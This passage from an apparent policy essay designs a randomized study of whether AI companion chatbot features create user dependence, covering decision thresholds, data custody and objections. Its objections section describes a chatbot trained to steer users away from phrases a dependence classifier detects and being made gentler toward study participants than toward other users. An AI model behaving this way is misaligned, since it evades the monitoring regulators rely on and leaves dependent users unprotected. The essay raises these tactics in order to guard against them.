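| The whole confidence interval is above zero | Turn the features off by default within 30 days |
| The interval includes zero but stays below 0.5 percentage points | Keep the features and continue the follow-up |
| The interval includes both zero and 0.5 points | Recruit more people |

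The first action needs only moderately strong evidence because it is easy to take and users could reverse it by turning the features back on. If the researchers also checked the results at six months, they would use a stricter limit to avoid a false alarm. They would immediately offer help to any participant who reported suicidal thoughts.

A university or statistics agency would hold the survey answers. The company would never see an individual's answers, because it could use them to find the people most likely to pay for more time with the chatbot. Researchers would receive coded records without names or conversations. The regulator and the company would get the results on the same day, and the public would get the totals even if they embarrassed the company.

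### Objections to the plan

If regulators judged a company by the number of dependent users its classifier found, the company could lower that number without reducing dependence. It could weaken the classifier or train its chatbot to steer people away from the phrases the classifier detects. A survey by outsiders is harder to manipulate, but the company might still give participants a gentler version of the chatbot than other users get. Researchers could look for this by comparing the chatbot's responses to participants with its responses to secret test accounts.

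Some people will also see the plan as surveillance in the name of safety. Participants choose to join the survey, but the larger search of the logs would include people who never agreed to take part. An opt-out setting is weaker than consent because many people won't notice it. A company could avoid this objection by running only the survey, but the survey alone would probably miss a small effect.

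The cost would be trivial for a large company but could ruin a small one, and an app with 50,000 users could not recruit 75,000 people. Bommasani and colleagues note that regulators can base duties on a product's number of users instead of the computing power behind its model. An app with fewer users than some threshold might only have to report incidents and basic usage totals. But small companion apps could be riskier per user than general chatbots, so a regulator might pay for one study that pools users from several of them.

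The company will probably replace its model before the year ends. Both groups would receive each new model at the same time, so the study could still measure the average effect of the companion features. To detect a model that made those features harmful for only two months, the researchers would have to compare results before and after each change. The results also might not apply to a future chatbot that spoke, remembered or behaved very differently.
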